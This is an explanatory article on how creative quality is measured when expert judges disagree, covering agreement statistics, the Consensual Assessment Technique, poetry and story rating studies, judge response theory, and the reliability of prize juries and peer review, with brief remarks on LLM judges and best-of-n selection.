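# Measuring creative quality in AI output when expert judges disagree

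## What does it mean to measure creative quality?

Creative quality is how good judges consider a story, poem, picture or piece of music to be as a creative work. It has no answer key, so researchers, magazines and prize juries measure it by asking people who know the field, and those people often disagree. AI adds a problem of scale, because a model can write more stories in an afternoon than a panel of editors could read in a year.

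Suppose three magazine editors, Ruth, Omar and Ines, read the same five short stories and score each from 1 to 10 without conferring.

| Story | Ruth | Omar | Ines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7.0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7.0 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6.3 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5.3 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 |

Ruth likes A best, Omar B and Ines C. Averaging their scores doesn't settle which is best, because A and B tie. But none of the editors much likes E, and A and B are the most sensible guesses for a fourth editor's favourite. Measuring creative quality means working out how much of such a table would stay the same with other editors, and whether that part is what people wanted to know.

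### Quality, originality and popularity

Most psychologists who study creativity start from a two-part definition, "effectiveness and originality". *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* calls this definition relatively consensual but finds two ambiguities in it. By this definition, originality is only one part of creative quality. A story told backwards in an invented dialect may resemble nothing in print and still bore every reader, and a ghost story with a familiar plot may be superb.

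The definition also leaves open to whom a work must be original and appropriate, a question Kaufman and Baer (2012) raise in *Beyond New and Appropriate*. A work that seems very original to an outsider may seem pedestrian to someone who knows the domain. Their answer is relevant experts. Prize committees already rely on such experts, as does the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT), the standard research method, in which experts rate a set of works independently and without set criteria. An expert judge is someone with training or professional standing in the field, such as a published poet judging poems. A lay reader is a judge with neither.

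Popularity is different from creative quality. Kaufman and Baer compare three American film awards that use different kinds of judges. The People's Choice Awards might be the best guide to which films will make money, the National Board of Review to which films critics admire, and the Academy Awards to which films will influence later ones. A publisher who wants sales has good reason to ask lay readers, but their answers measure a work's appeal to that audience.

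Using expert judgment to define creative quality is partly a stipulation. Kaufman and Baer hold that the collective opinion of a field's experts is the most valid judgment available at any given time. They concede that later experts may overturn it, and that a revolutionary work can change the rules that gave its judges their standing. An expert score therefore reflects the standards of one field at one time. That seems good enough for grading ordinary short stories, but it may not be enough for recognising a work that remakes the form.

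### Reliability and validity

Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that would repeat with other judges of the same kind. If the magazine replaced Ruth, Omar and Ines with three other editors and got nearly the same ordering of the five stories, the scores would be reliable. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) describes this as how far ratings generalise over independent, randomly sampled and interchangeable raters.

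Validity is whether a score measures what its users want it to measure. Suppose the three editors had given longer stories higher scores. They and any other editors with the same habit would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would not measure quality.

Kaufman and Baer report a study in which more than 100 college students rated poems for creativity. The students' average scores were highly reliable, at 0.94, but correlated at only 0.22 with the scores of people accomplished in publishing, criticising or teaching poetry. For short stories, the correlation between students and experts was much higher, at 0.71. The poetry scores show that high reliability does not guarantee validity, though low reliability does limit it, because scores that would not repeat cannot track anything very closely.

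### Consensus score plus error

Nearly all the statistics in this field rest on one simple model:

observed score = consensus score + error

The consensus score is the average a work would get from very many judges of the same kind. Statisticians usually call it the "true score", as in Hallgren (2012), *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, but that name suggests a fact about the work beyond what judges think of it, which the model does not require. Error is the difference between one judge's score and the consensus score. It includes the effects of tiredness, careless reading and private taste, which is a judge's stable liking for a work that other judges do not share. One round of scoring is not enough to distinguish private taste from a mistake.

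If errors are unrelated to consensus scores, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the consensus scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is then the consensus variance divided by the observed variance. Single-judge reliability is the reliability of one judge's scores before any averaging. If it is 0.3, 30% of the variance in those scores comes from differences between the works that other judges would also find, and the other 70% comes from the judge or the occasion.

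Harshness needs separate handling. Ines scores two points lower than Ruth on average. This cannot affect the ranking when both read every story, because Ines marks every story down alike. But if Ines had read only A and Ruth only D, both stories would have scored 6, even though both editors prefer A.

### The agreement figures

Studies report agreement in several ways, and the same fifteen scores can illustrate all of them. Some measures use categories instead of scores, so suppose each editor votes to print their two favourite stories and reject the other three.

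| Figure | What it reports | Value for the three editors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How closely two judges' scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. | Ruth and Omar 0.50; Ruth and Ines 0.60; Omar and Ines −0.20 |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | The share of variation in scores that lies between works. Versions exist for one judge or a panel's average, and with or without harshness as a source of error. | One editor: 0.30 without harshness, 0.24 with it |
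| Cronbach's alpha | The reliability of the whole panel's average score, leaving harshness out. | 0.56 |
| Cohen's kappa | How far two judges agree on categories, beyond what chance would produce. | Ruth and Omar 0.17 |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same idea for three or more judges. | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | One minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for scores or categories and tolerates missing ratings. | 0.16, on the scores |
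| Kendall's W | How far several judges' rankings agree, from 0 to 1. | 0.53 |

Raw percentages overstate how much judges agree because they include agreement by chance. In an example from Hallgren, two judges who label at random, each using one label 10% of the time and the other 90%, agree 82% of the time. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) applies a chance correction to almost any kind of rating. Krippendorff's alpha and Cronbach's alpha are different quantities, as the values of 0.16 and 0.56 show.

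An alpha of 0.56 and a kappa of 0.17 here describe the same people scoring the same stories, though a reader who saw the two figures in separate papers might conclude that the first paper's judges agreed much better. The alpha describes the average of three editors' scores; the comparable figure for one editor is 0.30. The kappa describes two editors, Ruth and Omar, and uses only their votes on which stories to print, not their full scores, which correlate at 0.50. Both vote to print B and reject C and E, so they agree on three stories in five, or 60%. Two editors who each picked two stories at random would agree 52% of the time. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.17.

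Reliability figures can vary widely with the statistic used. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, computed six versions of the ICC from the same four judges' ratings of six targets, and the results ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. In journal peer review, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 70 coefficients from 48 studies and found a mean of 0.34 for correlation-type figures and 0.17 for Cohen's kappa, though some of that difference may come from differences between the studies. Verbal labels do not help much. Hallgren cites a common scale on which an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent, but a panel can move from poor to excellent by reporting the reliability of its average rating instead of that of its individual judges.

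### What averaging buys

Averaging over judges leaves the consensus part of the scores alone and shrinks the error. If the judges' errors are independent, the error variance of a k-judge average is the error variance of one judge divided by k. Putting that into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula, where r is single-judge reliability:

reliability_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

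With r = 0.3, five judges give a reliability of 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68. Ten judges give 3 / 3.7, or 0.81, and twenty give 6 / 6.7, or 0.90. The gains shrink quickly, so going from one judge to five adds 0.38, while going from ten to twenty adds 0.09. For three judges the formula gives 0.56, which is the alpha of the three editors.

An r of 0.3 is not pessimistic, at least by the standards of research funding. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders and found single-reviewer reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29. The funders averaged between three and five reviews per application and reached reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. By the Spearman-Brown formula, they would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. *Assessing the Reliability of the SICOT Orthopaedic Research Award Selection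 Process* reports similarly low agreement in an eight-member prize jury, with an ICC of 0.29 when the jurors first scored the entries and 0.19 when they rescored them about three months later.

The formula also works in reverse, estimating a single judge's reliability from a panel's. The poetry study's 106 students had a combined reliability of 0.94, which implies about 0.13 for one student. From that, the formula predicts 0.60 for a panel of ten, close to the actual average of 0.58 that Kaufman and Baer give for random groups of ten. Shrout and Fleiss describe a psychologist who mistook a panel's reliability for a single judge's. The psychologist had 30 observers rate people's warmth and correctly reported that the average rating had a reliability of 0.90, but then drew conclusions about how single observers see warmth, even though the reliability of a single observer was under 0.30.

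Adding judges helps less than the formula predicts if their errors aren't independent, as when editors confer or have all learned the same prejudice from the same teacher. A bigger panel also only gets closer to the consensus of its own kind of judge. Adding students to the poetry panel would have measured the students' opinion more precisely without bringing it closer to the poets'.

### Why the spread of the works matters

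Reliability is the ratio of the variance in consensus scores to the total variance in a judge's scores, so it depends on the works as well as the judges. Suppose the consensus scores of a magazine's submissions have a variance of 3 and one editor's errors have a variance of 7, so that r is 0.3. An assistant then removes the weak submissions before the editor sees them. Among the remaining submissions, the consensus variance falls to 1, while the editor's errors stay as large as before. Single-judge reliability drops to 1 / 8, or about 0.13, and a panel of ten such editors now reaches only 0.59 instead of 0.81. Reliability falls because the remaining submissions differ less in quality, even though the editors judge as accurately as before.

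In a real example from grant reviewing, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, examined two sets of proposals: 2,076 sent to the US National Institutes of Health and 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Over the full range of proposals, single-reviewer reliability was 0.34 and 0.37. When they kept only the top-rated proposals, the estimate fell to zero in both sets once that group was less than about 70% of the total. An earlier study of 25 funded proposals had also found zero, and other writers had taken it as proof that peer review is arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues reject that reading. They add that with only two or three reviewers per proposal, the usual estimation methods can return exactly zero even when the true reliability is higher.

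The effect can even make the judges who agree most look the least reliable. Among the four Norwegian funders, reviewers at the Foundation Dam agreed most closely, with scores that differed from an application's mean by an average of 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. They also had the lowest single-reviewer reliability, 0.18, which Hesselberg and colleagues attribute to the narrow spread of Dam's scores. A reliability figure from a mixed set of student stories therefore cannot be compared directly with one from a prize shortlist. Drafts that one AI model writes for one prompt may well resemble the shortlist more than the mixed set.

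### Machine judges and large batches

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare works. A reward model is a model trained on human preferences to score works. Both are usually checked against human scores, so the reliability of those scores limits how closely either can match them. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes this point about grant reviewers. Under the simple model above, a machine that reproduced the consensus score perfectly would correlate with one editor's scores at the square root of that editor's reliability, which is 0.55 when r = 0.3. Its correlation with the average of ten such editors would be 0.90.

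Best-of-n selection means producing n drafts and keeping the one that a judge or model scores highest. The winning draft's score reflects partly what judges agree on and partly luck, so how often the winner is the best draft depends on how reliable the scores are. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) works out this relationship for selection in general.

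## How do creativity researchers get reliable verdicts from experts?

Teresa Amabile, an American social psychologist, introduced the Consensual Assessment Technique in a 1982 paper. She wanted to know how people's surroundings affect their creativity, and the creativity tests of the time were little use for this. Most treated creativity as a lasting trait, like IQ, and were designed to bring out differences between people, but an experimenter comparing two conditions wants those differences to be small. The scoring also tended to rest on the test designer's own idea of what is creative.

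Amabile defined a product as creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative", where appropriate observers are people familiar with the domain. This working definition specifies who should judge creativity but not what it consists of. She kept the usual two-part definition (novel and appropriate) for building theories, but her judges never had to apply it. Jeffries (2012) reports in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that Amabile ran several studies over five years to test whether such judges would agree.

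### A CAT study, step by step

*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) describes Amabile's best-known task, the paper collage, and the rules for judging it. Each participant gets cardboard, glue and pieces of coloured paper, and has about 15 minutes to make a design that "makes them feel silly". The task allows very different responses but needs almost no skill. If it needed more, differences in art training could hide the effect researchers were studying.

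The researcher then recruits the judges, usually about ten for collages. Most are professional artists or graduate students in studio art, and art teachers are included when children made the collages. Judges need enough experience to have their own sense of what is creative in the domain, and their levels of experience should be roughly equal. They need not have made admired work themselves. Amabile's early papers sometimes called the judges "experts", but the 2011 account requires only familiarity with the domain, because children and adults from many backgrounds agree well about collages. Far fewer people would be familiar enough with physics or computer programming to judge work in those fields.

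Judges work without conferring, and the researcher gives them no criteria or training. Earlier researchers had often supplied a definition of creativity or trained their judges to agree. Hennessey and colleagues object that such agreement is hard to interpret because it may only show that the judges learned the researcher's definition. If ten artists give a set of collages similar scores without discussing them, the agreement is more likely to come from the collages, or at least from how artists see them. Independence also keeps one judge's errors from spreading to the others, which is necessary for averaging their scores.

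Judges rate the works relative to each other rather than to the best art they know. If they compared the collages with a great museum's collection, nearly all would score 1, and the scores would not show which were better. Each judge also sees the works in a different random order, because judges get tired and a dull collage may look better after three worse ones. If everyone followed the same order, these effects would shift the scores of the same works, which would look like agreement.

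When a task is new, judges also rate technical quality and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can check whether they are using "creative" to mean only "well made" or "I like it". The researcher does this with a factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. For collages, creativity ratings have followed novelty ratings closely, while most ratings of technical quality have had no significant correlation with creativity. Hennessey and colleagues admit that the ratings are harder to separate in some other domains.

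Judges normally learn very little about who made the works, and one of Hennessey's experiments suggests this is wise. In it, 33 undergraduates in three groups rated collages by children and adults. One group was told the makers' true ages, one was given the ages reversed, and one was given no information. Judges who were given ages, whether true or false, gave higher scores than judges who were not. Agreement was acceptable in all three groups, so a reliability check would not have revealed the difference.

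The last step is to check the reliability of the panel's average score, usually with Cronbach's alpha. If it is at least 0.70, the researcher uses the averaged ratings as data. A large panel can meet this threshold even when its judges agree only weakly. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a panel of ten reaches 0.70 when single-judge reliability is only 0.19, while a panel of three would need 0.44.

### Artists, art teachers and psychologists

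In Amabile's first validation study, three groups at Stanford judged collages made by 22 girls aged 7 to 11. The groups were artists from the art department, art teachers taking a course there, and psychologists. Cseh and Jeffries (2019) report in *A Scattered CAT* that every group passed the 0.70 threshold for reliability, with the psychologists lowest at 0.73 and the art teachers highest at 0.88.

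Agreement between the groups was weaker. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) report in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* that the artists' average scores correlated at 0.65 with the art teachers' and at 0.44 with the psychologists'. They take the 0.44 as a sign that psychologists cannot simply replace artists as judges. That is probably right, but 22 collages are too few to estimate the gap precisely. A 95% confidence interval around the 0.44 runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.73, which includes the art teachers' 0.65.

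In another study, 14 people with no art training rated 20 collages by undergraduates and reached a reliability of 0.93. Amabile saw "no clear superiority of artists over nonartists" in how well judges agreed, and suggested that collages may be simple enough for almost anyone to judge. The high reliability shows that the untrained judges shared a standard, but it is unknown whether artists would have shared it too, because no experts rated those 20 collages.

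### Ten poets and 106 students

Kaufman and colleagues filled this gap for poetry, in the study that Kaufman and Baer later drew on. They asked 205 college students to spend ten minutes writing a SciFaiku, a haiku-like poem of three lines on a science-fiction theme. Two groups then rated the poems for creativity: ten published poets, several of whom had published books, and 106 students who had written none of the poems. The researchers asked every judge to read the poems twice, first sorting them into low, medium and high, then scoring them from 1 to 6. They also told judges to use the whole scale, with roughly equal numbers of poems at each level.

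The students' alpha of 0.94 was higher than the poets' 0.83 only because there were more than ten times as many students. Adjusted to a panel of ten, the students' alpha fell to 0.58. Kaufman and colleagues calculated that figure with the Spearman-Brown formula, although later summaries present it as an average over random groups of ten.

Running the formula backwards gives the reliability of one poet:

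r = 0.832 / (10 − 9 × 0.832) = 0.33

The same calculation for one student, starting from the unrounded alpha of 0.935, gives a reliability of 0.12. A single poet's scores, at 0.33, were therefore nearly three times as reliable as a single student's, but two thirds of their variation still came from the poet or the occasion. The 0.33 may also overstate the reliability of poets in general, because all ten had answered a notice on a website for alumni of one poetry workshop, and people who trained in the same place may share tastes that other poets lack.

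Random error explains little of the low correlation, 0.22, between the poets' and students' averages. Random error lowers a correlation, and dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two groups' reliabilities estimates what it would be without that error. Here, this gives 0.22 / √(0.83 × 0.94), or about 0.25. Recruiting more poets and students would therefore have barely raised the correlation, because the two groups were applying different standards.

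The poets also gave lower scores, averaging 3.09 against the students' 4.47. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people who read good poetry all the time have higher standards. But the students' highest average for any poem was 6.88, on a scale that was supposed to stop at 6, so the two groups may have used different scales. That would invalidate the comparison of averages but not the correlation.

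### How much expertise is enough?

Experts and students agreed more about short stories than about poetry. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) had ten published writers and 106 students rate 203 very short stories, which other students had written in ten minutes under the title "2305" or "Execution". Both panels had an alpha of 0.92 to 0.93, and their average ratings correlated at 0.71, or about 0.77 after correcting for random error. The researchers' explanation is that most people read some fiction and few read poetry. This is plausible, but comparing two domains can't really test it.

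They also point out that whether a correlation of 0.71 is high enough depends on how the scores are used. They cite a usual minimum of about 0.90 for scores that decide something about an individual, with lower figures acceptable for comparing groups. Amabile designed the CAT to compare groups, and averaging over the many collages in each condition evens out much of the error in individual scores. This averaging doesn't help someone who wants to know which collage is best.

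Judges with some experience are an obvious compromise for researchers who can't afford ten novelists. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) had 41 such people rate the same stories as the professional writers: working English teachers, two groups of trainee teachers, and students who did research on creativity. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with the writers'. The 12 creativity students alone reached 0.91, which is about the highest correlation to expect between two panels of that reliability, so they were practically as good as the writers, at least at judging ten-minute stories by undergraduates.

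The same study drew 100 random panels of ten from the 106 untrained students. The panels' reliability averaged 0.53, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts, but ranged from 0.35 to 0.75. The correlation between their ratings and the writers' ratings averaged 0.56 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.76. A researcher who recruited only one such panel could not have known whether it was one of the better ones.

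Having some experience seemed to help less in engineering. When 15 professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students rated the creativity of mousetraps, the engineering students' ratings correlated at 0.52 with the engineers' and at 0.96 with the psychology students'. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that engineering has a sharper divide between experts and non-experts. But the judges rated only five mousetraps, so the 0.52 correlation is a very imprecise estimate.

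More eminent judges do not always agree more. In Hickey's study of children's musical compositions, summarised by Kaufman and colleagues, three professional composers disagreed so much that their ratings were unusable, while music teachers agreed with each other and with music theorists. Hennessey and colleagues mention three professional artists whose ratings did not distinguish between students' artworks, although the students and their peers saw clear differences. Perhaps beginners' work all looks much the same to people with far more skill. Kaufman and colleagues suggested in the poetry study that creative writing teachers who read a lot of beginners' poems might be better judges of such work than prize-winning poets.

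Another shortcut is to train novices on examples. Dollinger and Shafran showed five people with psychology backgrounds 16 drawings together with artists' ratings of them. The five then rated 20 new drawings, and their scores for overall creativity correlated at about 0.90 with those of five artists. This breaks the CAT's rule against training, though the novices learned the artists' standard, not a researcher's. The study had no untrained group, so the training may explain only part of the correlation. The method also needs experts to rate the examples.

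### Works written to different prompts

Amabile compared works made to the same instructions to see what her experimental conditions had changed. Most real judging involves less similar works, as when a magazine editor compares a ghost story with a divorce story. Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, tested whether experts would still agree in such cases. They took 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems from a national sample of American eighth-graders' classroom writing, with as many as 30 different assignments in a single class. Thirteen judges, who were writers and editors, writing teachers, and creativity psychologists, rated everything by post without conferring.

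Their alphas were 0.94 for stories, 0.96 for narratives and 0.87 for poems. The table lists them alongside the earlier panels. The last column is calculated from each panel's reliability using the Spearman-Brown formula.

| Judges | Works | Panel reliability | Single-judge reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 non-artists | 20 undergraduate collages | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 10 published poets | 205 college students' poems | 0.83 | 0.33 |
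| 106 students | the same poems | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 10 published writers | 203 college students' stories | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 106 students | the same stories | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 13 writers, teachers and psychologists | 102 eighth-graders' poems | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| the same 13 | 103 eighth-graders' stories | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| the same 13 | 103 eighth-graders' narratives | 0.96 | 0.63 |

In both writing studies, one expert's score had a reliability of about a third for a poem and slightly over half for a story, even though the judges, the writers' ages and the assignments differed. With only two studies, the match may be partly luck. Baer and colleagues attribute their high figures to the unusually wide range of ability in a national sample. Reliability is likely to be lower when experts choose among stories of similar quality.

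As a more cautious check, Baer and colleagues correlated three randomly chosen pairs of judges for each kind of writing. The poetry pairs averaged 0.66, about twice what the alpha implies for a typical pair. The random draw seems to have picked pairs that agreed more than most, so the alpha is the better guide.

### Criticisms and replies

Researchers often call the Consensual Assessment Technique the gold standard of creativity assessment, but Cseh and Jeffries found that studies using the name differ widely in method. Panels have ranged from 2 judges, who rated 439 engineering designs, to 134 members of the public, who rated two phone products. "Expert" has meant at least eight years of professional product design in one study and three years of coursework in another. In a third, the judges were psychology postgraduates who trained together and discussed the task before rating. One data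 set seems to have required 3,564 ratings from each judge, and nobody appears to have studied how many works a person can meaningfully compare. Rating scales have ranged from three points to ten, often without explanation. Many papers don't say whether judges compared the works with each other or with the field at large.

A bad result is hard to learn from when the methods section is thin. If a panel's alpha is 0.50, the cause may be the works, the judges, the instructions or fatigue, and readers can't tell which. Cseh and Jeffries also worry that panels of more than ten judges can artificially inflate agreement. This seems only half right, because a larger panel's average is in fact more repeatable. The mistake is to read its alpha as a sign that individual judges agree.

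Defenders of the CAT mostly accept the case for better reporting. In the short-story paper, Kaufman and colleagues propose that researchers who use experts in the domain need no further justification, but those who use anyone else should show that such judges match experts on the same kind of work. Cseh and Jeffries want firmer standards that keep the method flexible enough for collages, poems and computer programs.

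Agreement among judges doesn't prove that their ratings are valid. Hennessey and colleagues write that reliability in the CAT is by definition "equivalent to construct validity", meaning that if appropriate judges agree that a work is creative, it is. Baer and colleagues reason the same way in concluding from high alphas that ratings across different prompts are valid. But the students who rated the poems also agreed with one another, and their ranking was quite different from the poets'. The definition therefore works only if students don't count as appropriate judges, and an alpha can't show who is appropriate.

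Kaufman and colleagues concede in the poetry study that agreement alone cannot assure validity, since experts may misunderstand the instructions, use unsuitable standards or have an agenda. They instead defend the method by appealing to the authority of experts, and the short-story paper adds that the method doesn't depend on any particular theory of creativity. This defence is reasonable for anyone who wants to know what the field currently values, but it won't satisfy someone who suspects that the field is wrong.

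CAT scores also apply only within the set of works that the judges rated together. A story that averages 5 among eighth-graders' stories might average 2 among published ones. Scores from two studies therefore cannot be compared, nor can scores for an AI model's stories in March and its successor's in June if the judges rated them in separate sets. Kaufman and colleagues admit in the short-story paper that full standardisation is impossible. Their partial remedy is to include some of the same works in both sets, much as exam boards repeat questions to link one year's paper to the next.

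A more recent critique, *Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?*, objects to the pursuit of consensus. If creative work tends to divide people, a method that averages opinions will favour works that everyone quite likes and treat contested ones as noise. In the paper's example, artists and craftspeople judged decorated Easter eggs on their beauty and on the risk of working on something so fragile, while priests and ethnographers cared more about tradition. A panel of artists alone would not have revealed this split. The paper proposes keeping the CAT but sorting works by how much the judges disagreed as well as by average score, so that a work with a high average and a wide spread gets a second look.

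Measuring how much judges disagree about each work would take little extra work, since the ratings already exist. But the paper suggests five to seven judges, and with so few, one careless judge can make an ordinary work look controversial. Ratings also have less room to spread near the ends of the scale, so judges can't have disagreed much about a work that averages 5.8 out of 6.

### Judge response theory

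A plain average counts every judge equally. Judge response theory, which Myszkowski and Storme proposed in 2019, drops that assumption. It adapts item response theory, the statistics used in many large exams, in which each question has its own difficulty and its own power to separate strong candidates from weak ones. Judge response theory treats the works as the candidates and the judges as the questions.

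Each judge gets two kinds of parameter. Severity is how good a work must be before the judge gives it a certain score. Discrimination is how sharply the judge's scores respond to differences in quality. In a common version of the model,

probability of a score of k or more = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − b_k)))

where q is the work's quality on the scale that the judges share, a is the judge's discrimination, and b_k is the quality at which this judge has an even chance of giving k or more. A severe judge has high values of b_k. A judge with a close to zero gives much the same spread of scores whatever the work is like.

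A simplified version, in which scores rise linearly with quality, shows what this adds. Suppose earlier ratings show that one judge, Nora, gives a middling story 6 and adds 2 points for each unit of quality. Another judge, Paul, gives a middling story 5 and adds only half a point per unit. Their random errors are equally large.

| Story | Nora | Paul | Plain average | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
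| X | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 0.82 |
| Y | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.24 |

Y has the higher plain average, and correcting for severity doesn't change that, since both judges read both stories. X is 2 points above Nora's usual score and 1 below Paul's, while Y is level with Nora's and 2 above Paul's. Accounting for discrimination puts X ahead. The best estimate multiplies each deviation by the judge's discrimination, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the squared discriminations. This gives (2 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) / 4.25, or 0.82, for X and (2 × 0 + 0.5 × 2) / 4.25, or 0.24, for Y. Paul's high score for Y counts for little because his scores mostly reflect error.

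The model has to estimate the parameters from the ratings, and it gives a high discrimination to judges whose scores move with the rest of the panel's. It therefore gives less weight to a judge whose scores don't, whether that judge is inattentive or sees something the others miss. With ten judges and a few dozen works, the estimates may also be too rough to improve much on an average. The approach has been slow to spread, and Myszkowski (2024), in *Item Response Theory for Creativity Measurement*, notes that item response theory is still largely missing from textbooks and popular statistical software.

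The model can also show where on the quality scale a panel is precise, which a single alpha cannot show. If most of the judges' b_k values lie at the low end, the panel will separate bad stories from decent ones but give nearly all the good ones top marks. The panel might have an excellent alpha over a mixed set of stories and still be poor at picking the best one.

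## Would a second prize jury choose the same winner?

Researchers who average ten artists' ratings of a set of collages can accept a rough ordering, but a prize jury has to name a single winner, and its choice can change a career. How likely a second jury is to agree depends partly on how the first one decides.

### How two prizes decide

The Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize, goes each November to a prose work in French. *Experts, Information, Reviews, and Coordination* (Lagios and Méon, 2021) describes how the prize's ten jurors choose the winner. Most are writers or other literary figures, they pick new members themselves, and in 2021 their average age was 69.5. They suggest books, debate them and draw up a first list of about 15, which they cut to 8 and then to 4. In the final stage, each juror casts one vote per round. A book needs an absolute majority to win in the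 first ten rounds, but only the most votes in rounds 11 to 13. If there is still a tie, the president's vote counts double in round 14.

The Queen Elisabeth Competition, held in Brussels for young classical musicians, is closer to the Consensual Assessment Technique. Candidates preselected by video play in up to three public rounds, according to the competition's *The competition proceedings*. Gilles Ledure, who chairs the jury but does not vote, says in *Jury Talk* that there is "no discussion, no deliberation whatsoever". Jurors mark individually and anonymously, and points from one round do not count in the next.

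Unlike CAT judges, the Brussels jurors all hear the candidates in the same order. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, add that jurors must enter their marks each evening and cannot change them after hearing later candidates.

Banning discussion doesn't give jurors equal influence either. If a jury averages its marks, a juror who uses the whole scale moves the result more than one who gives everybody a 7 or an 8. *Queen Elisabeth Competition* (Courtin, Gohard and Laruelle, 2025) uses the competition's historical data to study how jurors' marks affect the outcome and how much of that effect comes from the voting rule.

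### What jurors gain and lose by talking

Discussion lets jurors pool what they noticed. One may recognise that a novel borrows its plot, and another may explain a clue that the rest missed.

Scientific reviewing gives some idea of how much individual judges miss. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed reviews from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that in 2021 had two independent committees review the same papers. Only about a third of the points that one committee's reviewers made also came up in the other committee's reviews. The researchers estimate that one reviewer finds about 6% of the issues that further reviewers would eventually raise. Of the criticisms that a language model could check against the paper, 18% were plainly wrong, and a colleague who had read more carefully could have corrected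 them.

But jurors who talk also influence each other. NeurIPS 2021 offers an unusual way to check which effect is larger, because reviewers could revise their scores after reading the authors' replies and discussing the paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before this stage and 0.586 after it. If discussion had mainly corrected mistakes, the committees' scores should have moved closer together, but they hardly did. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but they reached opposite decisions. A jury therefore can't treat its own unanimity as good evidence that another jury would agree.

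Voting rules add another source of luck. Suppose four Goncourt jurors want novel P, three want Q and three want R, and the six who want Q or R all dislike P. P leads every early round but cannot reach the six votes needed for a majority. If the supporters of Q and R settle on a fourth novel, S, it wins without being anyone's favourite. If two admirers of P had replaced two of those six jurors, P would have won in the first round.

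A jury might keep some of the benefit by sharing facts and then voting separately. Liu and colleagues tried something similar by having a language model fill in a checklist of common criticisms for each paper before anyone scored it. In a study with 20 participants, the checklist cut the error in their ranking of papers from 0.48 to 0.22, measured against the conference's own ranking. The researchers warn that a shared list can draw attention away from anything not on it. This danger seems greater for novels, where much of what matters can't be checked against the text.

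### The same judge twice

If a judge gives the same work 8 today and 5 next week, private taste cannot explain the difference, because a stable preference would have affected both scores equally. Having a judge score the same work twice therefore measures that judge's own error. This is difficult with novels, because jurors remember them, but a wine competition can serve the same wine several times without telling the judges.

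*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* tests whether judges give similar awards to an identical wine, on the premise that an expert will. The difficulty of the test depends on what counts as similar. If a judge tastes one wine three times and picks at random among No Award, Bronze, Silver and Gold, all three awards will match 6% of the time and fall within one step of each other 34% of the time. The paper calculates such chance levels for each definition and then applies the test to judges at a major competition. Few passed, and many who failed had long professional experience.

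Literary jurors may not make errors this large, because they can spend days with a book and go back to it, while a wine judge gets a few sips. But the result shows that long experience doesn't guarantee consistency.

### When the order of appearance matters

In the piano final of the Queen Elisabeth Competition, twelve pianists play, two each evening. The organisers draw the order at random before the competition starts, so it should be unrelated to how well anyone plays. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, used this random order to test whether the ranking was fair.

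According to Ginsburgh and Weyers's figures for the 11 piano competitions between 1952 and 1991, pianists who played on the first three evenings took 16 of the 44 top-four places, and those who played on the last three took 28. An early pianist therefore had a 24% chance of a top-four place, and a late one had a 42% chance. Pianists who played on the first evening took the fewest of these places, 4, and those who played on the fifth took the most, 11. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in twenty, so the totals are suggestive but not conclusive. The effect was also much weaker in the violin competition.

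There is a plausible cause, however. Finalists have one week to learn a concerto composed for the occasion, which the jurors have never heard either. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, suggests that jurors become less severe as they get used to the piece. This would also fit the finding that whoever plays first on a given evening tends to rank lower.

An order effect of this size shows that luck moved some pianists up or down, but the rest of the ranking could still reflect how they played. The evidence therefore doesn't support Ginsburgh and Weyers's stronger conclusion that the finalists "seem to be randomly ranked".

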